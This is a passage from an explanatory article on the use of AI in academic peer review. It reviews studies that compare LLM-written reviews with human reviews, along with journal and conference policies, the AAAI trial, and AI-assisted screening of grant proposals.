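The task force also compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text were much harder to read, and used words such as "theory" and "mechanism" more often and words such as "sample" and "experiment" less often. A shift away from data is a bad sign in a review, though word counts are a crude guide to its content. The AI reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, possibly because the editors ignored them.

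### A comparison that the machine won

The strongest evidence against this gloomy picture comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared LLM reviews with human reviews that were much better than usual. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts well to comment on a paper before its author submits it to a journal. The experts read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

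The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human experts and no other tools, and once with web search and a prompt written for the task. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the human and machine reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and that a review won only if it came out ahead both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs without knowing which review was machine-written.

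Universo Abierto's *La revisión de artículos científicos mediante inteligencia artificial supera a la evaluación* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the machine review over the human one in every pair, and the editors chose it 87% of the time. When GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript, it still chose the machine review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington found no invented sources in the machine reviews, and the proportion of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews.

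The editors' verdict deserves the most weight, because an LLM judge may be biased toward another LLM's writing style. It is also the smallest part of the study, with 30 judgments on only ten papers. The editors' 87% corresponds to 26 of those judgments. Even if the judgments were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, which is still a clear win.

In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM had produced the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The second objection matters little, since the editors also preferred the machine-written reviews overall. The third is more serious, because a non-specialist can more easily tell that a review is thorough and well organised than that it is wrong.

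In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer made. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so an editor who replaced three human referees with three LLMs would get much less varied criticism.

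The poor reviews at *Organization Science* do not contradict the Harvard result. The journal's reviewers used whatever tool they had, often presumably to save time, whereas King and Worthington gave a leading model the whole paper, detailed instructions and its maximum reasoning effort. The difference suggests that reviews written with private shortcuts are a poor guide to what a journal could get by running a good system itself.

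### What the Harvard study answers

The study bears most directly on hallucination, one of Gómez-Rodríguez's reasons for caution. The machine reviews contained errors, so his advice to check them still holds, but the human reviews contained more. A rule that required checking only machine reviews would miss the larger source of mistakes.

His point about opacity is somewhat weaker for this use. Nobody can fully explain why Claude criticised a particular regression, but an author or editor can look at the regression and see whether the criticism is right. They can't check a bare verdict to accept or reject in the same way. The study did not test such verdicts, because rapidPeer tells its experts not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, arguing that LLMs can help to improve papers but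 that deciding what to publish needs an accountable editor.

The manuscripts carried no author names, so the study cannot show whether Claude would treat a famous professor and an unknown one differently. Bias against unusual ideas is even harder to rule out, and King and Worthington themselves warn that machine reviewing could favour conventional work and make science more uniform.

Confidentiality and responsibility depend on how an institution arranges the reviewing, not on how good the reviews are. Erz credits the two researchers with taking steps to keep the papers out of the companies' training data. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a personal chatbot account may not have done so. If a paper is wrongly rejected because of a machine review, the author needs a person to appeal to.

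Machine reviewing could raise or lower the number of submissions. Universo Abierto reports that it might cut the review process to about a week and a half. This would relieve referees, but months of waiting also discourage authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted, and Gartenberg and colleagues note that this delay is a real drawback of submitting to their journal. With a faster answer, authors would lose less time by submitting a weak paper. King and Worthington did not measure such collective effects or whether authors' revisions improved their papers.

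### Rules and tools in use

ICLR lets authors and reviewers use LLMs if they disclose it, and holds them responsible for what the model produces. This is close to Gómez-Rodríguez's advice to verify the output, but ICLR adds a penalty. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that reviewers can have their own papers rejected if their reviews contain false claims or invented references. A person can check for these faults, so ICLR can apply the penalty without a detector to prove who wrote the text. Disclosure is harder to enforce. Pangram's 21% figure can't be used to count the reviewers who broke the rule, because it doesn't separate those who disclosed their LLM use from those who didn't.

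Some publishers allow limited use but forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to outside chatbots, as Briefly reports. This protects confidentiality but also rules out the kind of use that did so well at Harvard, where the model read the whole paper. Publishers can avoid this conflict by providing the tool themselves, as Frontiers has done with its own platform for reviewers.

Springer Nature and Google DeepMind announced another in October 2026. Universo Abierto's *Springer Nature y Google DeepMind anuncian una colaboración de investigación* (2026) describes a prototype, based on Google's Gemini models, that helps reviewers navigate a manuscript, examine its figures and identify passages that need a closer look. Gómez-Rodríguez accepts this kind of role, in which the model assists and the reviewer makes the judgement. The companies have given no figures for the prototype's accuracy, the time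 it saves or its effect on reviews.

The largest trial so far took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. In 5,834 survey responses, participants generally preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions, among other things. The survey was optional, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The trial left the human workload unchanged because the AI reviews did not replace any human ones.

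Other measures apply to the papers. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. LLMs can draft these papers most easily because they need no new experiments. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's volunteer moderators, but authors who want to post such papers there must first submit them to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are already short of time.

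Spain has changed the incentive itself by giving more weight to the content of a researcher's work in the sexenio. The effect of this change on the number of papers will be hard to isolate because the new criteria and ChatGPT arrived within about a year of each other.

Science Media Centre's article describes how a Spanish funder, the "la Caixa" Foundation, used AI for the initial screening of grant proposals. The foundation trained a model on past proposals, both successful and unsuccessful, and applied it to 714 new ones. The model screened out 122, but human evaluators reviewed those and reinstated 46. The foundation eventually funded 34 proposals, including two of the reinstated ones. Montoliu presents this as a sign that AI screening may not be such a bad idea.

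The results also support having a human check. Of the 46 proposals that people reinstated, 4.3% won funding, close to the 5.4% rate for the 592 that the model had passed. Two of the 34 winners would have missed out on their grants if the model's decision had been final.
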